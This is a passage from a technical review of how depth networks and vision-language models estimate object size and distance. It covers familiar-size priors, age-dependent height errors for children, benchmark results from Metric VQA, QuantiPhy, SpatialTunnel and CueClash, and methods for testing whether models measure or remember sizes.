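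The table shows how often each system got the relation between two people right. People whose depths differ by less than 0.2 m count as equally far away, so there are three possible answers for each pair.

| Age group | 3DMPPE, the best earlier method | BEV without the age penalty | BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 39.3% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Children | 51.4% | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Teenagers | 60.9% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
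| Adults | 58.0% | 62.5% | 69.7% |

Adding the age penalty helped babies and children most, as one would expect if wrong body sizes had caused many of their errors. It helped adults too, perhaps because many pairs contain one adult and one child. But even the full system got about four in ten relations wrong for babies. The test doesn't measure errors in metres, and BEV assumes the same focal length for every camera.

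Using a different typical height for each age group also introduces errors. If a system mistakes a 1.5 m adult 20 m away for a child with a typical height of 1.2 m, it estimates the distance as 16 m.

#### Newer methods

Methods from 2025 and 2026 combine more sources of scale. According to *MetricPose* (2026), the method in *Towards Metric-Aware Multi-Person Mesh Recovery by Jointly Optimizing Human Crowd* (2025) uses typical heights and a depth map to position everyone in a crowd. Anny-Fit uses a body model for all ages, an age estimate from a vision-language model, and a metric depth map. Both methods still depend on learned sizes, either directly or through the depth network.

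*MetricPose* describes a correction that needs no typical height. It locates the ground from the camera's known height and the direction of gravity, then uses the contact between feet and ground to rescale the body and its distance together. This would give the child the right height and distance, subject to the usual errors of the ground-contact cue.

A current body model can also make people too small. In *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026), Mariani, Carvalho and colleagues applied SAM 3D Body, which reconstructs people from one view, to video of street intersections. The median estimated height was 1.33 m, compared with 1.44 m when they calculated body positions from several calibrated cameras. They attribute the underestimate to learned priors about body structure and to the cameras' long distance and steep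 angle.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Nobody had measured the pedestrians, and the single-camera method covered many people whom the other method discarded. "Stature" here is the vertical span of a set of body points that leaves out the top of the head, which at least partly explains why both figures are far below average adult heights. The 7 per cent difference between the methods is therefore better evidence of a problem than the larger gap between either figure and those averages.

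### Good averages and large errors

A person of roughly known height can also set the scale for everything else in the picture. *MetricHMSR* (2025) projects a reconstructed body onto the image and uses the depth of its visible surface to correct the depth map around it. The same paper describes an earlier method that paints people into images that contain none, so that their bodies can provide the scale.

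This could help when a depth network gets a scene's structure right but its scale wrong, which was the most common failure in Jiang and colleagues' tests. But if the system rescaled the whole depth map to match a person whose height it had misjudged, every distance in the scene would be wrong by the same factor, as with the playhouse door.

A system that assumes a typical height can have a low average error on a test set with few children, even if its errors for those children are large. Suppose it assumes the average adult height, and adult heights vary by the 5.6 per cent derived from the data of Bertoni and colleagues. Its average distance error for adults is then about 4.5 per cent. If one pedestrian in a hundred is a 1.2 m child, the overall average rises only to 4.8 per cent, although the error for each child is 42 per cent. If one in ten is, the average is 8.2 per cent and children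 account for half of the total error.

A system can use an estimate of each object's own size instead of the typical size for its category. In the full version of their method, Wu and colleagues asked people to estimate the size of the main thing in each patch of a photograph, and a program converted the answers into depths. The average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.048 when people estimated depth directly. Some of the improvement may have come from the program smoothing depth between similar neighbouring pixels. Labelling one image took three to five minutes. Still, people can give a lower estimate for an unusually small chair, which isn't possible when a system uses one fixed height for all chairs.

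Where a system must assume one height for every pedestrian, the best choice depends on the consequences of each error. Assuming 1.2 m would give the right distance for a child of that height but place a 1.7 m adult at 14.1 m instead of 20 m, so the car would brake too early for most people it met. Assuming 1.7 m gives a smoother ride and a better average score, but the car would brake too late for the child.

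## Do vision-language models measure objects or remember their usual size?

Current vision-language models (VLMs) seem to judge an object's size mostly from its usual size and partly from the image. On one set of photographs, a language model that never saw the images beat all 12 open VLMs that did. When asked which of two objects is nearer, many VLMs favour the one that looks larger or sits lower in the image, though stronger models do this less. There seems to be no published test of whether VLMs misjudge the distance in metres to an unusually small or large object.

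A model can answer "How tall is this mug?" by recalling how tall mugs usually are. The alternative is to measure the mug, which means turning the pinhole formula round once more:

$$H=\frac{hZ}{f}$$

This requires the distance *Z*, which has to come from something other than the mug's usual size, or the calculation goes in a circle. The ground-contact cue can supply it. Substituting *Z* = *fY*/(*y* − *y_h*) gives

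$$H=\frac{hY}{y-y_h}$$

where *Y* is now the camera's height above the surface that the mug stands on. The focal length has cancelled, and no remembered size of mugs is left in the formula. Most photographs don't come with a camera height, but a neighbouring object of known size can do the same job.

### Size questions with and without the picture

*Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on Metric VQA, a set of 10,813 questions about the height, width or depth of objects in photographs. Of these, 10,482 use frames from Objectron, a Google collection of videos that each centre on one object from nine everyday categories, such as chairs, cups and laptops. The other 331 use 70 photographs of cluttered kitchens, living rooms, desks and outdoor places. The researchers measured the objects in those scenes with a tape, and the dimensions ran from 0.8 to 245 cm. An answer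 counts as correct if it is within 10 per cent of the true value.

They tested 12 open-weight VLMs, which anyone can download and run, with between 3 and 397 billion parameters. For comparison, they gave ChatGPT 5.5 the questions without any image, and one person estimated all 331 dimensions from the cluttered photographs. A model's *text-only baseline* is its score when given only the question. The table shows the share of correct answers for ChatGPT 5.5, the human annotator and six of the VLMs.

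| | Cluttered scenes, no image | Cluttered scenes, with image | Curated frames, no image | Curated frames, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | 39.3% | – | – |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 36.9% | – | 32.4% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.8% | 30.8% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 19.0% | 20.9% | 24.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 23.9% |
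| LLaVA-v1.6 | 14.0% | 13.6% | 19.3% | 18.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 21.7% | 18.5% |

On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 did better without the image than any of the VLMs did with it. On the curated frames, only Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-235B beat it.

This result compares different models, and ChatGPT 5.5 may simply have learned more about the sizes of things. Meivar and colleagues did not test it with the images. The gap between ChatGPT 5.5 and the best VLM is also only about 20 questions out of 331, which is suggestive but not decisive. Comparing each VLM's scores with and without the images is fairer, and it shows that the images helped some of them. On the cluttered scenes, the images added 10 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-235B, 8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6 for Qwen3.5-397B, but only 2 for InternVL3.5-241B and none for LLaVA-v1.6.

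The human annotator got only about eight more answers right than ChatGPT 5.5, but their average error was 6.5 cm, compared with 9.5 cm for ChatGPT. So looking at the objects probably helped the annotator most by preventing large mistakes, which a count of answers within 10 per cent doesn't reflect.

The text-only baseline depends on whether the image is omitted or replaced with a blank one. Qwen3.5-397B answered 30.3 per cent of the curated questions correctly with no image, but 1.2 per cent with a blank grey image. Anyone who used only the grey image would conclude that the model knew almost nothing about usual sizes.

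### Showing the wrong object

Meivar and colleagues then altered the cluttered photographs in six ways and asked the same questions again. Four of the alterations covered most of the picture in grey. One left only the object in question visible, and another also kept a 50-pixel ring around it. A third showed a random rectangle with the same area as the object. The fourth showed only a different object from the same photograph, so a question about a microwave might come with a picture of a kettle.

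A model that answered from the words of the question alone would be equally accurate in all four cases, but 8 of the 12 models were clearly less accurate with the wrong object than with the right one. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 33.0 to 11.1 per cent, well below the 20.8 per cent it scored with no image.

That rules out pure recall from the question's wording. It doesn't show that the model measured anything, because a model that recognised the kettle and gave a kettle's usual height would also get the microwave wrong. The model may use the image only to choose which remembered size to give. Even then, the image could help with ordinary objects, because seeing that a chair is a bar stool narrows down its likely height.

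The surroundings added little for the strongest models. Qwen3-VL-235B did about as well with everything except the object greyed out (33.0 per cent) as with the full photograph (30.7 per cent in the same comparison). If it had been measuring objects against their neighbours or the floor, removing those should have lowered its accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy did fall, from 30.4 to 23.7 per cent, so it may make some use of the scene. The ring of surroundings clearly helped five models, none of which was among the three largest.

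### Zooming and bending the picture

For the fifth alteration, the researchers took the picture that showed only the object and scaled the object to 1.4 or 0.6 times its original size in the image. If a model's estimate were proportional to apparent size, its answer for the enlarged version would be 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33, times its answer for the reduced one.

No model behaved like that. When the object grew, the median change in the answer was zero for all 12 models. When it shrank, Gemma3-4B's answers were typically 20 per cent smaller and LLaVA-OneVision's were typically 17 per cent smaller. Several other models became less accurate, but their answers didn't consistently get larger or smaller.

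We would expect a model that uses remembered sizes to give stable answers, but those answers are also correct, since enlarging a photograph of a mug doesn't change the mug's size. A plain grey background also has no ground or neighbouring object to measure against, so even a model that could measure would have to rely on memory. Meivar and colleagues say that several mechanisms could explain the result.

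The last alteration bent the whole photograph as a distorting lens would, moving each point from distance *r* from the centre to

$$r'=r(1+kr^2), \qquad k=\pm 0.15$$

The distortion curves straight lines, which disturbs perspective but leaves objects recognisable. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B got clearly worse with both directions of bending, by 3.5 and 5.3 points. For eight models, neither direction had a clear effect. Meivar and colleagues conclude that VLMs make little use of the scene's geometry. The evidence is rather weak, because the distortion is mild. It shifts a point halfway out from the centre by less than 4 per cent of that distance, so a model could make rough use of perspective and still give much the same answer.

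### What fine-tuning changed

Meivar and colleagues tested whether models can learn to measure by training three of the smaller VLMs further on the curated frames. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable values to a model instead of retraining all of it. On the cluttered scenes, which were not used in this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose by 11.6 points from 6.0 per cent, LLaVA-v1.6's by 9.9 from 13.6, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 2.1 from 20.8.

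The researchers repeated the altered-image tests after training and found that each model had improved in a different way. LLaVA-v1.6 now gained about 8 points from the image, up from none before. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly became better at using objects' usual sizes when the image provided little information. None of the three models became more sensitive to apparent size or perspective.

This may reflect the training data more than what VLMs can learn. The curated frames cover nine categories with three dimensions each, so a model could answer many of the questions by learning 27 typical sizes, and the training did little to encourage measuring instead.

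### From a remembered size to a wrong distance

Metric VQA is about size, so applying it to distance is an inference. If a VLM gives the same height *Ĥ* for every member of a category and also uses that height to estimate distance, the error law implies that its estimate will be the true distance multiplied by *Ĥ*/*H*. For example, if it uses a height of 10 cm for every cup, it will estimate that a 6 cm espresso cup 60 cm away is 1 m away. A robot arm acting on that estimate would reach 40 cm too far.

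The same reasoning applies to the benchmark's size errors. On the cluttered scenes, Qwen3.5-397B's answer was within 10 per cent of the true size for 30.8 per cent of the questions and more than twice the true size for 7.6 per cent. If the model calculated distances from these answers, with the right focal length and perfect pixel measurements, each distance would be off by the same factor as the size, so about one in 13 would be more than double the true distance.

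But a VLM's answer about distance need not agree with its answer about size. It may have learned that people usually photograph cups from about half a metre away, and answer "50 cm" whatever the cup looks like. It may also use the ground as a cue. Zooming would help to tell these possibilities apart. A model that combines a remembered size with apparent size should place the reduced object 2.33 times as far away as the enlarged one, whereas a model that recalls a usual distance should give the same answer both times. Meivar and colleagues say that others could extend their method to distance and other quantities.

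Most objects in Metric VQA were ordinary, and remembered sizes work fairly well for those. An espresso cup, a doll's chair or a child among adults would be a harder test, and the text-only baseline should score much lower in such cases.

### When the stated size contradicts experience

A user could correct a remembered size by telling the model the real one. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs use such information. The benchmark has 3,355 questions about 569 short videos of moving objects. For each question, the model gets an object's size, speed or acceleration in real units and has to work out another quantity.

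In one video, a yellow car is 5.67 m long and the model has to estimate its width. The car is 135 pixels long in the image, so each pixel corresponds to 4.2 cm. It is 58 pixels wide, which makes it 2.44 m wide. The same conversion turns the car's movement in pixels per second into a speed.

Li and colleagues score each answer against ten tolerances and report the average share that a model meets. Of 21 models, ChatGPT-5.1 did best with 53.1 out of 100, just below the human average of 55.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 46.0. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

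For a subset of 161 questions, the researchers first removed the video, then restored it and multiplied the stated value by a factor between 0.001 and 700. This changes the correct answer by the same factor. For example, if a car's stated length is 5,670 m, its correct width is 2,436 m.

| Model | Video and true fact | True fact, no video | Video and altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
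| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Most of these models kept more than half of their score without the video, and ChatGPT-5 scored higher. All of them did worse with the altered fact. Li and colleagues conclude that VLMs mostly memorise rather than reason. They write that most models' scores dropped by 80 per cent and the strongest model's by 70 per cent, but their table shows smaller drops for several models, including 51 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

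"Mostly memorise" also seems too strong because the models scored around 30 out of 100, which means they adjusted their answers to the altered number a good part of the time. A model that ignored the altered number and gave the right answer for the original one would score at most about 1, because even the smallest increase is fivefold and puts the old answer 80 per cent off.

A model can adjust its answer to a stated fact without measuring the video. When Li and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.1 that the car was 5,670 m long, it described this as implausible in its written reasoning. It then used a typical ratio of width to length for cars instead of the pixels, and its answer scored close to 0.9 out of 1. When the car has an ordinary shape, the score can't show whether the model remembered the car's proportions or measured them.

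In another video, a simulated basketball accelerated at about 1 m/s² on what looked like a normal court. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the value for ordinary gravity. It had used a remembered constant that the video contradicted, the same kind of mistake as giving a child an adult's height. The researchers picked these examples from repeated runs to illustrate how the model can fail, so they don't show how often it fails.

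The altered facts are also far more extreme than anything a car or robot would meet. A reader who saw "5,670 m" might reasonably assume it was a typing error. The experiment included no changes as small as making a pedestrian 1.2 m tall, so it doesn't show whether a VLM would use that kind of information.

### Comparing with a reference object

Another way to correct a remembered size is to compare the object with something else in the picture. If the two are equally far away, their physical sizes are in the same ratio as their apparent sizes. In general,

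$$H=H_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z_{\text{ref}}}$$

An upright sheet of A4 paper is 29.7 cm tall, so a mug beside it that looks a third as tall is about 10 cm tall. If the sheet is instead twice as far from the camera as the mug and the model doesn't account for this, its estimate of the mug's height will be double the true height.

*Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (2024) introduces Q-Spatial Bench, which has five categories of questions about sizes and distances, and a prompt that tells vision-language models to reason from reference objects. The prompt significantly improved their answers without further training, which suggests that the models could make comparisons they didn't make unprompted.

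The poor results in Metric VQA may partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to answer with a single number and so left little room to work through a comparison in writing. Comparison seems to have helped in QuantiPhy, where models did better on videos with several moving objects than on videos with one. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra objects served as standards of comparison.

Asking models to measure more carefully usually lowered their scores. Li and colleagues split each question into four steps, from measuring the known object in pixels to converting the result into real units. Only three of the 21 models improved. ChatGPT-5's score rose from 34.2 to 53.7, but ChatGPT-5.1's fell from 56.1 to 27.7. Many models got an early number wrong and used it in later steps. Judging that a mug is about a third as tall as a sheet of paper may be easier for them than measuring the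 mug in pixels.

A model that judges a mug's size by comparing it with a sheet of paper still relies on a remembered size, but the paper's instead of the mug's. This works well when the reference object is more standardised than the target, as A4 paper is, and badly when the reference is an unusual size, like the playhouse door mentioned earlier.

### Larger means nearer

Some studies have asked VLMs about distance, but only about which of two objects is nearer. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialTunnel, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of a square corridor containing two objects, each a sphere or a cube. In one version, both distances stay fixed while the sizes change, with the farther object ranging from a third of the size of the nearer one to three times as large. The score is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer,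 so guessing yields 0.5.

They tested several small open models before and after extra training on up to two million spatial questions.

| Model | Average over all sizes | Farther object smallest | Farther object largest | Size-bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.589 | 0.609 | 0.553 | 0.057 |
| Molmo-7B, extra training | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.643 | 0.246 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.487 | 0.043 |
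| NVILA-Lite-2B, extra training | 0.828 | 0.895 | 0.689 | 0.207 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.743 | 0.061 |

Extra training made Molmo-7B much better on average, but its size-bias gap, the difference between the two ends of the range, grew more than fourfold. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied more on apparent size. Its score on the misleading pictures still rose, from 0.553 to 0.643. The model improved everywhere, but most where size pointed to the right answer. The original model was close to guessing, which left little room for a gap.

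Training doesn't always produce a large gap. RoboRefer-2B builds on the same base model as NVILA-Lite-2B and has a similar average score to the further-trained version, with a gap of only 0.061. But its training used more than 20 million questions and included depth images, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

Spheres and cubes have no usual size, so these results concern the relative-size cue, not the familiar-size cue. The models' mistake is to treat the object that looks larger as the nearer one.

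In photographs of real objects, remembered size can prevent a model from judging an object to be nearer just because its image is larger. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a mug 10 cm tall at 1 m is 100 pixels high in the image, and a sofa 80 cm tall at 3 m is 267 pixels high. The sofa seems nearer if judged by relative size alone. Combining the image heights with the objects' familiar sizes gives the correct distances, 1 m and 3 m.

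*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* includes such a test, using photographs of rooms and distances from a depth sensor. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the nearer object in 89.2 per cent of pairs when that object also looked larger and sat lower in the image. It did so in 77.5 per cent of pairs when the nearer object looked smaller and the two were at similar heights in the image. If the model had made full use of the objects' usual sizes, it should have avoided many of those errors. So a VLM that evidently knows how large sofas are when asked doesn't necessarily use this knowledge to judge distance.

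The drop was much larger in computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, from 94.4 to 50.2 per cent. The objects in the photographs had a usual size, which may have helped the models. The researchers instead suggest that the drop was smaller for photographs because the conflicts in them were less extreme.

### Higher means farther

VLMs also tend to treat whatever is higher in the image as farther away, a crude version of the ground-contact cue. This rule works for objects on a flat floor below the camera but fails for a lamp on the ceiling. In the photographs from *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues*, the lower object was nearer in 76 per cent of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger-looking object was nearer in only 58 per cent of pairs with a clear difference in size. Position is therefore a more useful cue than size for a model trained on ordinary pictures.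 In the computer-generated scenes, misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size did in eight of the 11 models tested. The driving networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested also relied more on position than on size.

Min and colleagues point out that common benchmarks hide models' habit of treating the higher object in an image as the farther one. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, the farther object is higher in the image in 81 per cent of the depth questions and lower in only 11 per cent. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7 per cent when it was lower.

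In the main version of SpatialTunnel, the objects can sit on the walls and ceiling as well as the floor, so an object's height in the image does not indicate its distance. Min and colleagues moved each of the two objects around the corridor through 16 positions without changing its distance. They also tested closed models on this version, scoring their final yes-or-no answers.

| Model | All questions | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
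|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 61.3% | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 95.3% | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.9% | 95.8% | 90.9% |

When GPT-5.2 could reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 34 points and the gap between the two groups halved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly better when the farther object was lower. So the habit is not a fixed property of VLMs. However, Min and colleagues did not test the closed models on the version with changing sizes, and they analyzed internal representations only in open models.

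### Frontier models with nothing to remember

In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested newer models on scenes where remembered sizes are useless. He rendered spheres, cubes, cylinders and cones on a grey plane and chose their sizes at random, independently of shape. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged statements about the scenes, with the reasoning setting on low. For each kind of statement, Dan identified a shortcut based on the flat picture and made it right exactly half the time. He measured the difference in accuracy between items where the shortcut was right and items where it was wrong.

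For statements about which object is closer, the shortcut was to choose the one that covers more pixels. The difference was between −2 and 0 points, so these models no longer chose the larger-looking object as the nearer one. They could still have used vertical position in the image, because the lower object was nearer in all these items.

The models did worse when they had to compare physical sizes at different distances. For example, they had to judge statements that an object would fit through the gap between two others. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit easily. All three models said it wouldn't fit.

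On the medium-difficulty version of this task, the models were more accurate when the shortcut gave the right answer than when it gave the wrong one, by 32 percentage points for Opus 5.5, 45 for Gemini and 65 for GPT-5.5. Dan compared the models with a simple program that scales each width in pixels by how far below the horizon the object is, much like the formula *hY*/(*y* − *y_h*) above. When an object looked narrow enough to fit but was too wide, the program was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Opus 5.5, 47 for GPT-5.5 and 43 for Gemini. When the gap ran away from the camera and so looked narrower than it was, the program was almost always wrong, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini were right more than half the time.

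The models could compare sizes. They answered 99 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly when given the objects' positions on the ground as numbers and an exact definition of each relation. Giving them exact pixel measurements and each object's distance reduced the gaps from 32, 45 and 65 points to 10, 20 and 17. Most of the difficulty was therefore in getting distances and measurements from the picture. Setting reasoning to high also reduced the gap for Opus 5.5 from 32 to 10 points and raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 33 to 57 per cent on the items where the shortcut was wrong.

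Opus 5.5 was also good at judging which of two objects was physically taller, and it did about equally well whichever one looked taller in the picture. On the medium version, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each had a 17-point gap depending on which object looked taller. So at least one frontier model can compare the physical heights of objects it has no remembered size for. Estimating an object's height in centimetres or its distance in metres would also require a scale, and these scenes contained nothing of known size to provide one.

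## How can one show that a model relies on remembered size?

The clearest test uses two objects that are equally large and stand in the same place but belong to kinds that usually differ in size. A model that relies on remembered size will place them at different distances, in the ratio of their usual sizes. Shrinking a single object provides weaker evidence, because a model that treats every small image as a distant object would also place the shrunken object farther away. Measurements inside a model can show that it has information about size or depth, but not that it uses this information to estimate distance.

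### What four ideal models would answer

Suppose two adults, each 1.7 m tall, stand side by side 20 m from the camera in the earlier examples (focal length 1000 pixels, 1.5 m above a flat road). Each is 85 pixels high, with feet 75 pixels below the horizon. The table shows how four ideal models would estimate the distance to one of them after various changes. The other adult stays the same, except in the last two rows, where the whole scene or picture changes.

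Three of the models rely on one cue each, and the familiar-size model uses the usual height of each kind of object. The fourth model measures correctly, using the real focal length and camera height and detecting when someone is standing on a platform.

| Change | Familiar size | Relative size | Ground contact | Correct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | Equally far | 20 m | 20 m |
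| The adult walks to 40 m | 40 m | Farther | 40 m | 40 m |
| Apparent size: a half-size replica on the same spot | 40 m | Farther | 20 m | 20 m |
| Identity: a traffic cone 1.7 m high on the same spot | 8.8 m | Equally far | 20 m | 20 m |
| Contact point: the adult stands on a platform 0.75 m high | 20 m | Equally far | 40 m | 20 m |
| Physical size: the whole scene, with its distances and the camera's height, at half scale | 20 m | Equally far | 20 m | 10 m |
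| The whole picture, enlarged twofold | 10 m | Equally far | 10 m | 20 m |

If a tester shrinks the adult in an editing program and keeps the feet in place, the picture matches that of the half-size replica. Apparent size and physical size therefore change together in that row. To change physical size alone, the tester has to shrink the whole scene, including the camera's height, which leaves the picture unchanged. Only a model given the camera's new height could then answer 10 m.

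A model that uses familiar size and one that uses relative size both give a greater distance for the replica, so shrinking doesn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, one can replace the adult with a traffic cone that has the same apparent size and contact point. Only the familiar-size model's distance estimate changes, because traffic cones are usually about 0.75 m high, much shorter than an adult.

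A model may combine familiar size with other cues. If it gives familiar size a weight *w* and otherwise measures correctly, it would place the half-size replica at 20 × 2^*w* metres, or 28.3 m if *w* is one half. Testing several sizes shows whether the model's answers follow this curve. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* varied apparent size in this way. As the farther object grew in the image, the model became steadily more likely to call it the nearer one. A gradual response like this is better evidence than a single wrong answer, because anything odd about the altered picture could cause a single error.

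### How a test can mislead

Enlarging the whole picture, as Noor and Arifin did, also moves the contact point, so the familiar-size and ground-contact models produce the same error. Shrinking an object towards its centre instead of its feet moves the contact point too. If the tester halves the adult's size this way, the feet rise from 75 to about 54 pixels below the horizon. A model that used only ground contact would then estimate 27.9 m, and a tester who thought that only size had changed would conclude that the model gave familiar size about half the weight.

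Pasted objects can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or no shadow, and a network may miss them, as MonoDepth missed the fridge and the dog in van Dijk and de Croon's experiment. The tester would then measure the distance to the road behind the object. The road behind the middle of the adult is 46 m away, and the road behind the middle of the half-size replica is 27.9 m away, so a network that detected neither figure would seem to place the smaller one nearer. One safeguard is to also paste in each object at its original size and check that the network separates it from the road.

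A model may resize a picture before processing it. Doubling the file's pixel dimensions may then leave the model's input unchanged, so a stable answer would not show whether the model relies on remembered size. The test has to change how large the object appears within a frame of fixed dimensions. Meivar and colleagues did this in their zoom test, but they still list resampling inside the model as one possible reason the answers stayed the same.

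Resizing can also make an object too small to recognise. If a model shrinks a picture from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide, a child 60 pixels high becomes 15 pixels high. If the tester resizes the picture and the depth network takes the focal length as an input, the tester also has to reduce the focal length by the same factor.

A test that removes a cue can miss a model's reliance on it. Meivar and colleagues point out that when several cues support the same answer, a model can lose one and still answer correctly. For example, a model that normally relies on familiar size might switch to ground contact when the tester hides what the object is. The tester can avoid this problem by making the cues disagree.

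Another way to test this is to start with almost no cues and add them one at a time. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos did this in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), using scenes of five similar objects on a level surface. One object is between 10 and 100 per cent larger than the others and farther away, or smaller and nearer, so that it appears at the same depth as the rest from the chosen camera position. Raising the camera adds vertical position as a cue, and moving the odd object along the line of sight adds relative size. Using common objects with similar shapes but different sizes adds familiar size.

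Twelve VLMs were asked whether the odd object was nearer or farther than the others. Their accuracy ranged from 47 to 56 per cent, and none was above chance. The depth network Depth Anything V2 did better. The VLMs' scores don't show that they specifically ignore familiar size, because they were also near chance with the other cues. In a preliminary trial, the models almost always chose "not sure" when they could. The two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small.

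A model that is guessing can seem unaffected by a misleading cue. In the SpatialTunnel test by Min and colleagues, object size changed the scores of the Qwen2.5-VL-3B versions by less than 0.02, but all those scores were close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The researchers warn against taking this for robustness. A score far below chance is much more informative, because a model that guessed would not be wrong that often. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues*, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right in 98.6 per cent of rendered scenes when both cues agreed with depth, but in 7.4 per cent when vertical position was misleading.

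The size of the measured effect also depends on the scoring method. Min and colleagues compared Molmo-7B's accuracy when vertical position was helpful and when it was misleading. The gap was 8 points when they averaged the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and 28 points when they counted its final answers.

### What a text-only baseline proves

A text-only baseline shows how many questions a model can answer from their wording and from memory. If the model does clearly better with the picture, the picture helped. If the scores are equal, the model may still have used the picture. Suppose it gets 30 out of 100 questions right both with and without the picture. A model that ignored the picture would get the same 30 right each time. A model that measured objects badly might get a different 30 right with the picture, with only about nine in common if the successes were unrelated.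 Comparing individual answers can separate these cases even when the total scores are equal.

Testing whether a model relies on memory when it has a picture requires unusually small or large objects, for which the remembered answer is wrong. A high baseline doesn't show that the model relies on memory in that case.

Metric VQA showed that a blank grey image can give a much lower baseline than no image. Some models also fail to answer in one of these two conditions. On the benchmark's cluttered scenes, LLaVA-v1.6 gave a usable number for only one of 331 questions with a grey image, and Molmo-7B returned nothing without an image.

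For a test of distance estimates, the most useful text-only question is how large such objects usually are. The model's answer can replace the tester's guess in the error law. If a model gives 50 cm as the usual height of a traffic cone, familiar size predicts that the model will place the cone in the table at 5.9 m instead of 8.8 m. This works only for models that answer in text, and the size a model states may differ from the size that affects its distance estimates.

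### Reading information from inside a model

While a model processes a picture, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a particular fact from them, while the model itself stays unchanged. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues*, the fact is which of two objects is nearer. The researchers average the activations over each object's part of the picture, subtract one average from the other, and fit a weight for every number in the result:

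$$p(\text{A is nearer})=\sigma\left(w^\top d+b\right), \qquad d=c_A-c_B$$

Here *c_A* and *c_B* are the two averages, rescaled before fitting; *w* holds the weights; *b* is a constant; and σ turns the total into a probability.

A probe can learn shortcuts, such as that cups are usually nearer than sofas. The researchers therefore tested it on pairs of object categories that had not appeared together in its training photographs. It was right on 84.4 per cent of these, compared with 84.5 per cent overall. They also replaced photographs with a grey image while keeping the question and the objects' positions the same. For photographs in which vertical position was misleading, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.6 to 40.3 per cent, so it depended on what was in the picture.

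The main limit of a probe is that a model can contain information without using it. On rendered scenes where vertical position was a misleading cue to depth, a probe found the right depth order in Qwen3-VL-8B's activations 99.0 per cent of the time, but the model answered correctly only 42.8 per cent of the time.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may encode it in another form. Just before the model answered, a probe for the nearer object was close to chance on rendered scenes, but a probe for the letter of the correct option was right up to 91.3 per cent of the time.

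In the DepthCues benchmark by Danier and colleagues, a probe correctly picked the physically larger of two objects 83.6 per cent of the time with DINOv2, 83.5 per cent with Depth Anything V2 and 68.4 per cent with CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions.

This probe is a small two-layer network, so it could compute part of the size judgment itself. That is less of a concern because a linear probe did only slightly worse. Danier and colleagues also replaced the activations with pixel coordinates to test how well location alone could predict the answer.

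The larger problem is that most objects in ordinary photographs are close to their usual size. A probe can correctly rank a car as larger than a pedestrian by identifying both, without measuring either. Danier and colleagues note that the task involves knowing which categories are larger.

In one of their examples, probes on all five of the best models classified a trailer as larger than a car when it was smaller, which could come from a remembered size for trailers. In another, all five classified a car as larger than a van, which remembered size would not predict. Liu and colleagues also object that the benchmark's photographs don't isolate cues. They labelled a random sample of 100 and found several other depth cues, including occlusion and vertical position, in 60 to 80 per cent.

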